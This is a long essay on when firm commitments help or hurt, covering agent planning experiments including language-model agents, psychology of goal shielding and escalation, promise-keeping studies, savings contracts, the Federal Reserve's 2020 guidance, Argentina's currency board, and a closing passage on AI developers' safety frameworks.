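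One result seems to conflict with Bratman's theory. The adaptive agent reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, although that should make reconsideration less attractive. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during longer planning. But the agent's rule in the Tileworld compares distances and expected new holes without subtracting planning time, so its behavior doesn't show that less commitment was best. The agent also knew how fast its world was changing, which people and companies usually have to guess.

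### Language models that plan too often

Developers now build agents from language models, which read a description of their situation and write their next action. A common method, called ReAct, prompts the model to reason before every action, much like a cautious agent. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is too often. They had the language model Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on, or never. The model played Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, and searched for a route through a network it could only partly see. They ran each version 100 times in each environment.

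The model did best in both environments when it planned at an intermediate frequency. Planning at every step used more computation and gave worse results. In the network, the model that always planned also retraced its steps most often, which suggests that it kept changing its plan. Paglieri and colleagues found a similar pattern with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in a text-based game.

The games paused while the model was thinking, so it did not miss opportunities by planning at every step, whereas in Pollack's Tileworld it would have. Paglieri and colleagues attribute the harm partly to instability. In their framework, the harm from instability is proportional to how often the agent plans, multiplied by one minus the average quality of its plans. Instability therefore harms an agent with a plan quality of 0.6 four times as much as one with a plan quality of 0.9, when both plan equally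 often. Long records of past reasoning may also have distracted the model from the most important information, which would be a side effect of writing plans down, not of changing them. If instability is the main cause, stronger models should be able to replan more often without harm.

Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it usually planned either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to choose when to plan. They first had it imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model planned at varying intervals, and then rewarded it for progress in Crafter, with a penalty for long plans. It scored 0.387, against 0.379 for the untrained larger model, and wrote 85% less text. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of better-timed planning from the effect of practice at the game. The planning model also beat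 a small model that had the same two stages of training but never wrote plans, which is a fairer comparison.

The reward stage also improved how the small model handled its plans. It completed 20% of them, up from 16% after imitation alone, and appropriately discarded 41%, up from 35%, as judged by another language model. Without the imitation stage, a model trained to choose when to plan did worse than one trained never to plan. Agents may therefore need to learn when to reconsider before the freedom to do so helps them.

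### Temptation and other people

The best degree of commitment in these experiments depends on how fast the world changes and how much effort it takes to reconsider a plan. This supports Godwin's complaint that a fixed plan wastes later information, but only where the agent can use that information well and with little effort. The simulated agents also had the same goal throughout. Unlike a smoker trying to quit, they had no reason to distrust their own later decisions, and they lacked the motives that keep people in failing projects.

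An agent should review its plans less often if reviewing might tempt it to drop a sound one. In the second row of the table above, a review takes 2 steps and the best interval between reviews is 20 steps. If each review also carries a 10% chance that the agent will wrongly drop a sound plan and lose 60 steps, the average loss per review rises from 2 steps to 8. The best interval is then 40 steps, even though the world is changing at the same rate.

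The agents also didn't promise anything to anyone. Bratman points out that he will be more willing to make a lunch appointment with a friend, and to go out of his way to keep it, if he knows she rarely reconsiders such appointments. Suppose she has a 5% chance of cancelling each time she reconsiders. Bratman can be 90% sure that she will come if she reconsiders twice before lunch, but only 60% sure if she reconsiders ten times.

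## Do commitments narrow people's attention and worsen their choices?

Godwin claimed that promises draw attention away from the merits of an act. Psychologists have tested related ideas, but mostly on goals and plans that people adopt for themselves. These are weaker commitments than promises, because nobody else has a claim on the result. Experiments on promises mainly measure how often people keep their word, rather than what they notice.

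### How one goal crowds out others

In *Forgetting all else* (2002), James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski reported six studies of goal shielding, the tendency for commitment to one goal to make other goals harder to bring to mind. Their basic method was to briefly show people a word for one of their goals and time how quickly they recognised words for their other goals. People were slower after a goal word than after a neutral one, especially if they were strongly committed to that goal.

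Shielding was strongest against goals that served the same broader purpose, and weaker against goals that would help achieve the main goal. A donor who has settled on giving to one hospital may therefore find it hardest to think of other ways to help the sick, which are the alternatives Godwin wanted her to weigh. But shielding also helped people reach their main goal, and being slightly slower to recognise a word is very different from missing a better opportunity.

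People who have moved on from making a decision to planning it also pay less attention to information unrelated to any goal. In three experiments, Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) compared people who were still weighing up a decision with people who were planning how to carry one out. Both groups did a computer task while irrelevant words appeared at random, and those still deliberating were better at recognising the words afterwards. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2011) regard closed-mindedness as useful at the planning stage, because someone who has already chosen needs to ignore distractions. But a person who shuts out distractions could also miss something important, such as the smell of smoke while preparing a talk.

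Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, measured attention and choice in the same people. (This is the psychologist Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher who wrote about resolutions.) Their 30 healthy volunteers filled fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish, and earned a reward only when a net was full. Each net could hold only one kind, so switching to another meant emptying it. The amounts on offer drifted and occasionally jumped, so emptying the net and starting again was sometimes the better choice.

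All 30 volunteers stuck with a net for longer than a near-optimal computer strategy would have, and they became more reluctant to switch as the net filled. In a second session, the researchers flashed the three seafood symbols on a screen between turns and asked where each had been. Volunteers located the symbol they were collecting more accurately (d = 0.42) and more quickly (d = 0.61) than the other two. Here d is the difference in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Volunteers who favoured their own symbol more also tended to persist too long with a net (correlation 0.50).

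As their net filled, volunteers responded less to changes of any kind, but their sensitivity to better offers elsewhere fell more than their sensitivity to a collapse in their own offer. If this holds more widely, people will notice that a project is failing sooner than they notice a better alternative. In Godwin's example, a man has promised money to a good cause when a nobler one appears, which is the kind of change people would be slower to notice.

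Holton and colleagues also tested 23 patients with brain damage. Five had damage to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain where activity had tracked the healthy volunteers' progress. These five were less prone than the other patients to persist too long, and they filled a net in 0.76 fewer turns on average. However, they did no better than healthy people of the same age, and five patients is a very small sample. It is also unclear from the study whether narrow attention caused the excess persistence or an eagerness to finish caused both.

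### Sticking with a goal after the odds change

In the fishing game, switching emptied the net. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed that penalty in *Building momentum*. Their participants collected three kinds of token and scored whenever they had seven of one kind. They could switch kinds at any time without losing the tokens they had. The odds changed every 30 rounds. For example, one kind might turn up on 80% of attempts and the other two on 20%.

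Suppose a player needs two more cat tokens to complete one set or five more hat tokens to complete another, and each round gives her a 20% chance of a cat and an 80% chance of a hat. The cats will take ten rounds on average and the hats about six, so she should collect hats. When the fullest set was not the best one to pursue, participants still chose it more often than the best one. In another version, Aenugu and O’Doherty told participants the odds at the start of each block, but not which token was most likely to appear. This weakened the bias but did not remove it.

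Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum, which is their progress toward it multiplied by how fast they have recently been progressing. In computer simulations, this shortcut did about as well as looking ahead when the odds drifted gradually, but worse when they suddenly reversed. A habit of persistence can therefore be sensible when circumstances change slowly and still fail when they change abruptly.

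People who set a goal also tend to stick with a poor method of reaching it. Columbia Business School describes experiments by the marketing researchers Elizabeth Friedman, Guy Voichek and Ravi Dhar, who paid participants to rearrange letters into words. After a first attempt, participants could switch to picking the shorter of two words, an easier task that paid slightly more. Those who had set themselves an earnings goal were significantly less likely to switch. The same pattern appeared in 12 other studies, including some on healthy eating and investing.

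Progress towards a numerical goal seems to make people overrate the method they are using. The effect was weaker when the goal had no number, and when people chose between methods before making any progress. Prompting people to consider the advantages of both methods made them much more willing to switch. Participants in these experiments knew about the better method but misjudged it, so telling people about an alternative may not be enough unless they also compare it with their current method.

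### Plans that specify when to act

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links an action to a cue, as in "If it is six o'clock on Monday, then I will go to the gym." A contingent commitment has the same form. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which found that such plans helped people reach their goals (effect size 0.65). At that size, a typical person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

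A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found that planning had effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. Plans worked better when they had an if-then format, when people rehearsed them and when people were strongly motivated. Just choosing a time doesn't always help. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), the economist Mariana Carrera and colleagues asked some of 877 gym members to choose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks. These members went no more often than a control group who recorded their past visits instead.

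A plan can also stop people thinking about the goal, which helps when those thoughts are distracting. In *Consider it done!* (2011), E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister reminded participants of goals they had not yet achieved. Thoughts of these goals intruded while participants were reading, and made them worse at solving anagrams. Both effects disappeared when participants first made specific plans for the goals. This fits Verbeek's description of a settled plan as a solved problem.

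The following year, in *Committed but Closed-Minded*, Masicampo and Baumeister found that people who had made specific plans could miss other opportunities to reach the same goal. Bayuk, Janiszewski and Leboeuf (2010), in *Letting Good Opportunities Pass Us By*, had similarly found in four experiments that planners were less likely to respond to useful opportunities outside their plan when they were thinking concretely, about how to do things rather than why. This suggests that planners who keep the purpose of the plan in mind may avoid the problem.

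These results are compatible with the meta-analyses, which mostly measure whether planners reach the goal they planned for. Suppose a plan raises someone's chance of taking a planned opportunity from 50% to 70%, but lowers her chance of taking an unplanned one, if it appears, from 40% to 20%. If the unplanned opportunity is worth twice as much and she can take both, the plan helps on average as long as the unplanned opportunity appears less than half the time.

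People can also plan to be flexible. In a 2007 study, Marlone Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen found that people who had planned how to respond to disappointing feedback gave up a failing strategy more readily than people who had only set themselves a goal. Johannes Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) found that an if-then plan to deliberate thoroughly made people adjust their decisions more when new information arrived. In both studies, the "if" was the kind of news that should prompt a change of course, but such plans, like any contingent commitment, cover only the situations the planner thought of.

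### The dispute over goal setting

In a 2002 review, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading advocates of goal setting, reported meta-analyses in which specific, difficult goals improved performance by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations compared with telling people to do their best. Such goals work partly because they direct attention towards the relevant activity and away from others.

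In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), the management scholar Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues argued that this same effect causes systematic harm. One of their examples was the Ford Pinto. Ford wanted the car to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and go on sale by 1970, and managers rushing to meet these goals signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. Ordóñez and her colleagues also cited an experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger, who asked students to improve a paragraph containing grammar and content errors. Students given the goal of correcting the grammar were more likely to miss the content errors than students told to do their best.

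Locke and Latham replied in the same journal that Ordóñez and colleagues had relied on anecdotes and misrepresented the research. They argued that the failures came from badly chosen goals or dishonesty, and that advocates of goal setting had long warned about these dangers. On this view, anyone who wanted the students to correct the content too should have given them a goal that covered it.

That remedy works only if the person setting the goal knows what else will matter. Ford could have added a safety goal because car makers already knew that cars can catch fire. It is harder to write a goal for a problem that nobody has thought of. The two sides also disagree about which results to count. An experimenter who marks only the grammar will conclude that the goal helped, while one who also marks the content may conclude that it did harm. Many of the studies in favour of goals measure performance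 only on the task that the goal specifies, so they provide little evidence about what people neglected.

Even when the aim is uncontroversial, whether a goal helps can depend on what it targets. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2017) reports two field experiments with almost 4,000 students. Setting a goal for course performance had no detectable effect on results, but setting a goal for the number of online practice exams to complete led students to complete more of them and do better in the course.

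Some flexibility can even strengthen a commitment. Sharif and Shu (2021) tested goals with an emergency reserve in one field study and four laboratory studies. An example is a goal of exercising seven days a week with two emergency days off, which demands no more than a goal of five days. After missing a target, people with a reserve persisted more and did better in the long run. They felt they had made more progress and so remained more committed. The experiments concern setbacks, though, and a reserve is less useful when a setback is a sign that people should stop.

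### Investing more in a failing project

Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest, or investing more, in a failing course of action. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw asked 240 business students to act as a company's financial officer. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that an earlier officer had made this choice. Staw then told all the students how the chosen division had performed over the next five years, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

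| Who made the first choice | Results of the first choice | Average later investment in the same division |
|---|---|---|
| The student | Bad | About $13 million |
| An earlier officer | Bad | About $9 million |
| The student | Good | About $9 million |
| An earlier officer | Good | About $8 million |

Students gave the most money to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Any good reason to put more money into a struggling division would apply equally whoever had chosen it. Staw concluded that people invest more to justify their earlier decisions. The students had the bad results in front of them, so they had not just failed to notice that circumstances had changed. Godwin's remark about attention does not cover this danger, in which people see the bad news but have a motive to explain it away.

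J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) found little sign of the effect when they asked people to make decisions about advertising and product design. But in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of more than three decades of research, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues concluded that people escalate more when they are responsible for the original decision and when they have already invested more.

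Evidence from banks is consistent with this. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that the banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. The replacements had less reason to defend the loans, but new managers may also want to take losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors.

In a 1986 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found that people were less likely to continue with a losing project when they were told explicitly what else they could do with the money. Friedman and her colleagues' prompt, which asked people to compare two methods, worked similarly.

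### What changes when the commitment is a promise

None of these experiments involved a promise to another person. Their findings probably apply in part to promises, since people who make a promise usually plan how to keep it and are responsible for having made it. But unlike a private goal, a promise involves another person, who can point out that circumstances have changed or release the promisor.

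Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested what people who make promises care about. He paired 192 students in Jena, Germany, and let them exchange short messages. A computer then chose one student in each pair. That student could take €14 and leave the other with nothing, or share by taking €10 and giving the other a five-in-six chance of €12, worth €10 on average. Most students had promised to share if the computer chose them.

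Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch but their partners did not, so partners who had received a promise had the same reason to expect the money whether or not they had been switched. Deciders who had promised to share did so 73% of the time with the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Deciders who had made no promise also shared about 54% of the time.

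People therefore gave some weight to having made the promise themselves, beyond its effect on the other person's expectations. This fits Godwin's view of how promises influence people. It is less clear that the promise narrowed their attention. In 96% of cases, deciders chose to read a new partner's earlier messages. They looked into the change of circumstances and largely stopped treating the promise as binding. But they did not have to discover the swap themselves, because it was announced on screen.

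Economists in Rome later used the same swap with 226 students and got a different result. In their version, only the student who would later decide whether to share could send a message. Deciders who had promised to share did so 74% of the time with their original partner and 70% of the time with a new partner who had received someone else's promise, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate fell to 59% when the new partner had received no promise. These deciders seem to have cared about what the other person expected. Vanberg's students may have behaved differently because exchanging messages made them feel they had reached an agreement.

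Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, also found that promises influenced people's behaviour only if the experimenters delivered them to the other person. A promise that arrived too late to affect the other person's decision still had some influence, but less than one that arrived in time. So the other person's reliance on a promise isn't the only reason people keep it, but they don't seem to keep it merely to be consistent with their own words either.

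Promises can be effective even when breaking them has no foreseeable penalty. *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with 406 German students. Researchers gave some students €4 and a chance to promise to return at least half. Of those who promised, 63% paid, compared with 22% of a control group who could simply decide whether to return any money. But the experiment gave students no new reason to change their minds after promising.

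Experiments on contracts come closer to testing a change of circumstances. *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms* discusses a setting in which a buyer and a seller make an agreement before learning whether the seller's costs will be high or low. A rigid contract fixes a price at which the seller would lose money if costs are high. A flexible contract sets a price range, and the buyer chooses a price from it once the costs are known. They can then trade in either case, but a seller who hoped for a higher price within the range may feel cheated. Allowing the parties to renegotiate a rigid contract can save the trade when costs are high, while causing less resentment than a flexible contract would.

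People also care why someone wants to be released. In *Unbundling Efficient Breach* (2017), the economist Maria Bigoni and colleagues varied whether one party wanted to leave a contract to avoid a loss or to take a more profitable opportunity. The other party was more willing to renegotiate, and accepted less compensation, when the aim was to avoid a loss. Someone who has agreed to sell a table may therefore find it easier to get out of the sale if delivering it would now lose them money than if another buyer has offered more, even if the sums at stake are the same.

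## How have savers, governments and central banks fared when held to earlier commitments?

Commitments outside the laboratory can last months or years, long enough for circumstances to change. Savings schemes are the easiest to judge because researchers can offer a scheme to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who were not offered it.

### Locked savings accounts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test an account that locked people's savings until a date they had chosen or until they had saved an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its main attraction. The bank offered it to 710 existing or former clients, and 202 (28%) opened one.

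After a year, the average balance of clients assigned to receive the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group's, an increase of about 80% of their average starting balance. The average includes clients who turned the account down, so the gain for those who opened one was about four times as large.

The estimate is imprecise, though. The bank also visited a third group to encourage saving in their existing accounts, and the average gain over that group was small enough to be due to chance. The share of clients who increased their balance by more than a fifth gives firmer support, because a few large savers affect it less. That share was 6 percentage points higher among clients assigned to receive the offer than in the encouraged group.

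The lock restricted withdrawals but didn't require further deposits, and half of the accounts never received one after the first 100 pesos. Only six of the 62 clients who chose a target amount reached it within the year. Savers could withdraw early if they brought a hospital bill, a death certificate for a relative or proof that they had moved away. Nobody did so in the first six months, so the experiment provides little evidence about savers whose circumstances change while their money is locked up.

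### Savers who broke their own contracts

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a more demanding account at another bank in the same region. Clients agreed to make a deposit every week or two and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they fell three deposits behind. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one. By the date each person had set for reaching their goal, a control group with ordinary accounts had saved an average of 27 pesos. People offered the new account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, while an account that only locked up savings raised the average by 148 pesos.

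But 63 (55%) of the clients who opened the more demanding account defaulted, and only 51 completed their plans. The typical penalty was about a day's wage, and 31 clients lost everything they had paid into the account.

Clients might have defaulted because they had bad luck or because they had misjudged themselves. John tests these explanations by looking at when clients stopped paying. Bad luck should be spread across the plan, but 35 clients never made another deposit after opening the account. In a later survey, people reported emergencies such as illness or job loss at a rate of about 2.8% a week. At that rate, only about three of the 114 clients would have had an emergency in the first week. Over a typical plan of 16 weekly deposits, emergencies could have affected about 37% of clients, so the timing of the defaults is stronger evidence against bad luck than their total number.

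The clients' choices also suggest misjudgement. About 80% picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed. People whose survey answers showed time inconsistency, but who said they rarely felt tempted, were especially likely to open an account and then default. Those who recognised their temptation tended to decline the account or choose a larger penalty. Like the runner whose penalty is too small to keep her running, the defaulters gave up and lost their money as well. Their contracts were too weak to change their behaviour, the opposite of Godwin's complaint.

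Changed circumstances explain some of the defaults. Clients who reported more emergencies defaulted somewhat more often, as did those with little say over their household's money. John suggests that the second group had not expected saving to cause conflict at home. If so, giving up may have been a sensible response to what they learned.

Defaulters seem to have learned from the experience. When the bank offered a second round, about two-thirds of clients who had completed their plans signed up again, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. John also describes an earlier experiment in which smokers in the Philippines staked savings on passing a nicotine test six months later. Offering the contract raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who signed it failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos.

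### Do the right people choose commitments?

If people understand their own weaknesses, those who choose a commitment should be the ones it helps. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of an American gym. Members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so the only good reason to choose it was to push oneself to go. Nearly half chose it. When the researchers assigned it to members at random, it increased attendance by about 3.5 visits.

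Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than a certain number of times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the limit. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, and it is hard to see how the same person could need both. The researchers infer that many people choose such contracts partly by mistake. Members also became less interested in contracts to go more often after learning that people at the gym tended to overestimate their future attendance.

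Based on a model of self-control, the contracts left the people who chose them worse off by an estimated average of $8 to $19, depending on the number of visits required. Some people missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end of the month, sometimes when the visits were no longer worth the trouble. A payment for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently. These figures are less certain than the attendance records because they depend on the model's estimate that each visit brings long-term benefits worth $9.66.

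The control groups in these experiments had no binding commitment, so we know fairly well what people do when left to choose. They save very little and exercise less. It is harder to tell whether that is worse for them, since a poor family may spend the money it doesn't save on something it needs. The experiments also can't show what a particular defaulter would have done without the contract, though someone who stopped after one deposit probably lost the penalty and gained nothing.

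### The Federal Reserve's promise to wait

There is no control group for testing how a commitment affects a central bank. In 2020 the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, made a commitment that many economists blame for its slow response to inflation. Inflation had been below the Fed's 2% target for most of the previous decade. The Fed's main interest rate was also already close to zero, so the Fed had little room to cut it further to help the economy recover from the pandemic.

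A central bank in that position can still encourage borrowing by promising to keep rates low for longer than people expect, because the interest rate on a long loan depends partly on what people think future short-term rates will be. Such a promise, which economists call forward guidance, works only if people believe the bank will keep it even when it would prefer to raise rates. No law enforces the promise, so the bank has to keep it mainly for the sake of its reputation.

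In August 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a new policy framework that put more emphasis on employment and allowed inflation to exceed 2% for a while after a period below it. The Federal Reserve's September 2020 statement then said that it expected to keep its main rate between 0% and 0.25% until the economy met three conditions:

- the labour market had reached what the bank's rate-setting committee judged to be maximum employment;
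- inflation had risen to 2%;
- inflation was on track to moderately exceed 2% for some time.

The economy had to meet all three conditions. The guidance therefore set no limit on how high inflation could go while the committee waited for employment to recover. Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, reconstruct what happened next from the committee's minutes and its members' speeches. The inflation figures below cover the preceding 12 months, as first published, and use the committee's preferred price index.

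| Date | State of the economy | The committee's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Inflation passes 2% | Keeps rates near zero |
| September 2021 | Latest inflation figure 4.2%, unemployment 5.2% | Members most worried about inflation suggest a first rise by the end of 2022 |
| October 2021 | Inflation reaches 5% | Keeps the guidance unchanged at its next meeting |
| December 2021 | Latest unemployment figure 4.2% | Agrees that the inflation conditions have been met, but waits for maximum employment |
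| March 2022 | Latest unemployment figure 3.8% | Raises rates for the first time |
| June 2022 | Inflation peaks at 6.8% | Is already raising rates |

The December meeting is the clearest evidence that the guidance mattered. Members expected inflation to stay above 2% for several years, and most thought the economy could reach maximum employment soon. Changes in interest rates take many months to affect prices, so there was little point in waiting for the final condition. Romer and Romer conclude that the committee felt bound by its guidance.

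The committee could have acted sooner without breaking its word. Its statements included an escape clause, under which it would adjust policy if risks emerged that could prevent it from reaching its goals, but it never used the clause. The committee also decided what counted as maximum employment, so it could have declared that condition met. Instead, it held to an ambitious definition. In September 2021 John Williams, the committee's vice chair, pointed to very high demand for workers but said there was still a long way to go.

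Eggertsson and Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve's board, also conclude in *The inflation surge of the 2020s* that the guidance delayed the response. They think that if the Fed had acted sooner, inflation would still have risen and persisted, but probably wouldn't have risen as far, and the Fed might have been able to raise rates more gradually.

Economists disagree about which part of the commitment did the harm. Romer and Romer blame the employment condition and the decision to wait for actual results instead of acting on forecasts. They put little blame on the policy of making up for past low inflation, because prices rose so fast that inflation had averaged 3.8% a year within nine months of the policy's adoption. But Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimate how the bank set rates before and after 2020 and find that it began to respond to average inflation instead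 of current inflation, which delays action when demand surges. Evans (2024), in *Considerations for a Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy Framework*, defends the framework as broad and flexible enough to handle many situations. If he is right, the problem was the narrower promise the committee made in applying it.

### Would a free Federal Reserve have acted sooner?

Bad forecasts may also explain the delay. In a Mercatus Center interview, the economist Joseph Gagnon recalled that almost nobody saw the surge in inflation coming. The committee, its staff and nearly all private forecasters expected it to fade on its own. Without guidance to keep, the committee would have relied on the same forecasts, so it would probably still have left rates alone through the summer of 2021.

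Other central banks were late too. The Bank of England first raised its rate in December 2021, when inflation was 5.1%, and the European Central Bank waited until July 2022, when it was above 8%. Both had issued guidance, but neither had promised to wait for maximum employment. Sweden's central bank publishes a forecast of its own interest rate but doesn't treat it as a promise. In February 2022 it expected not to raise the rate until the second half of 2024, but it did so that April.

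Central banks in Norway and New Zealand acted earlier, in September and October 2021, but inflation still passed 7% in both countries the following year. This fits Eggertsson and Kohn's view that earlier action could have reduced the surge but not prevented it. The comparison is rough, because energy prices and government spending affected each country differently.

Without its guidance, the Federal Reserve would most likely have raised rates a few months earlier, perhaps in the last quarter of 2021. By then its forecasts had changed, and the employment condition in its guidance was the main remaining reason to wait. The minutes record what the committee said about the guidance, but they can't show what it would have decided without it. Members who wanted to keep rates low for other reasons could have cited the guidance as a justification.

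If the promise lowered borrowing costs in late 2020 and early 2021, it helped the economy when unemployment was high, and that counts in its favor. The delay in 2021 is stronger evidence that the bank should have included a limit on inflation than that it should have made no promise at all. Such a limit would have done little harm if inflation had stayed low, as the committee expected.

Guidance can also make a bank less responsive in calmer times. Between 2004 and 2006, the committee raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point at 17 meetings in a row, after saying that it would move at a measured pace. Romer and Romer doubt that this was the best response to 17 different sets of news. They advise the bank to use explicit guidance sparingly, mainly when it intends to bind itself. Eggertsson and Kohn recommend that it test each promise against several quite different scenarios and build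 in more flexibility, even if this makes the promise less effective.

When the Federal Reserve completed a review of its framework in August 2025, it dropped the plan to aim for inflation above 2% after a period below it, and it stopped describing its employment goal only in terms of shortfalls. The Fed now says that employment can sometimes exceed its estimate of the maximum without necessarily threatening stable prices, but that it might still act before inflation appears. When its two goals conflict, it aims for a balanced approach that takes into account how far it is from each. These changes remove much of the reasoning behind the 2020 guidance, but a future committee could still make a similar promise the next time rates are close to zero.

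### Argentina's currency board

Argentina's government deliberately chose a commitment that was much harder to abandon than the Federal Reserve's guidance, which the Fed could have dropped at any meeting. By 1991 few Argentines had reason to believe another promise to stop inflation, because consumer prices had risen by about 2,300% in 1990 and several earlier plans had failed. In 1985, for example, the government froze prices and introduced a new currency, but high inflation soon returned.

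In March 1991 the Argentine congress passed a law that fixed the exchange rate and required the central bank to exchange the national currency for dollars on demand. From 1992 one peso was worth one dollar. The central bank had to back the money it issued with foreign reserves, so it could no longer print pesos to pay the government's bills. This arrangement is called a currency board, although Argentina's was slightly looser than the textbook version because its reserves could include Argentine government bonds payable in dollars.

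| Year | Average consumer price inflation | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 2,300% | about −2% |
| 1994 | 4% | 6% |
| 1995 | 3% | −3% |
| 1997 | 1% | 8% |
| 1999 | −1% | −3% |
| 2001 | −1% | −4% |
| 2002 | 26% | −11% |
| 2003 | 13% | 9% |

For several years the commitment did what the government wanted. Inflation fell to 4% within three years, and the economy grew quickly. After Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994, savers pulled money out of Argentine banks and output fell, but the government kept the exchange rate fixed. Growth returned in 1996 and reached 8% in 1997.

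Conditions changed again in 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debts and investors became wary of lending to countries like Argentina. In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall sharply. The peso was also rising with the dollar against other currencies, which made Argentine goods expensive abroad. A country with a floating currency can respond by letting it fall, but Argentina had to wait for its wages and prices to fall, which is slow. If a country's prices are 20% too high, and they fall by 1% a year while foreign prices rise by 2%, closing the gap takes about six years.

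By October 2001 unemployment in Argentina was 18%, and people were rushing to withdraw their savings before the peso lost its value. In December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots followed, the president resigned and his successor announced a default on the public debt. In January 2002 congress ended the fixed exchange rate, and by the middle of the year a dollar cost almost four pesos. Output fell by about 18% between 1998 and 2002, and by late 2002 more than half of the people in the country's cities were living in poverty.

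The commitment made the eventual devaluation more damaging. Because the law fixed the peso at one dollar, people felt safe borrowing in dollars even if they earned pesos, and by 2001 most bank loans were in dollars. A shopkeeper who owed $10,000 needed 10,000 pesos to repay it before the devaluation and would have needed more than 30,000 six months later. The government tried to limit the damage by converting many of these debts into pesos at the old rate, but this passed much of the loss on to banks and savers. A penalty for abandoning a commitment that a government can bear in one year may be ruinous ten years later, once people have come to rely on the commitment.

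### What could Argentina have done instead?

If Argentina's government had kept its discretion in 1991, very high inflation would probably have continued, at least for a time, as it had under discretion through the 1980s. But the government could have chosen a looser commitment. Peru ended its hyperinflation while letting its currency float, though it took until 1997 to bring inflation below 10%, which Argentina had done by 1994. Brazil stabilised prices from 1994 with an exchange-rate policy that was easier to change than Argentina's. These examples suggest that Argentina's rigid rule helped it reduce inflation faster, although its people may have needed more convincing than Peru's or Brazil's.

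By 1999 the case for discretion was much stronger. Brazil devalued that year, and its economy grew slightly in 1999 and by about 4% in 2000, while Argentina's shrank in both years. But Argentine firms and households owed much more in dollars than Brazilian ones, so a devaluation would have caused more bankruptcies in Argentina. Leaving the peg in 1999 would probably still have been less damaging than leaving in 2002, because Argentina would have avoided three years of recession and further borrowing, but nobody can say how large the difference would have been.

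Some economists blame government spending more than the exchange rate. The International Monetary Fund lent to Argentina throughout the period, and its evaluation office concluded in 2004 that Argentina's leaders had failed to correct their policies early enough, and in particular had borrowed too much for a country with a fixed exchange rate. With less debt, the government might have been able to support the economy through the recession and keep the peso's value. This doesn't entirely excuse the commitment, which was partly meant to force governments to control their spending. When money ran short in 2001, provinces got around the limit on printing pesos by paying workers in bonds that circulated as cash.

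The least painful time to abandon the fixed rate was probably around 1997, when the economy was growing and investors were still willing to lend. But the rate had just survived the crisis of 1995, and a government that gave it up then would have seemed to be throwing away its main achievement. Two years later the reasons for leaving were much clearer, but investors were nervous, and even a hint of devaluation could have started a run on the banks.

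## Did AI developers' safety commitments keep measures that no longer served their purpose?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence can change their safety commitments much more easily than Argentina could end its fixed exchange rate, which required changing the law. Since 2023, several have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, and each company can rewrite its own. Even so, someone who helped design these policies argued in February 2026 that his employer's framework had come to constrain the company too much and had diverted effort from work that would do more for safety.

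### Thresholds, safeguards and an implied pause

A safety framework is a contingent commitment. The company names a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and commits to having those safeguards ready when a model reaches it. It then tests its models to check whether they have reached the threshold.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more capable. The ASL-3 protections, for example, are for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. They include a deployment standard meant to stop people misusing the model and a security standard meant to stop them stealing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run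 the model without the developer's safeguards.

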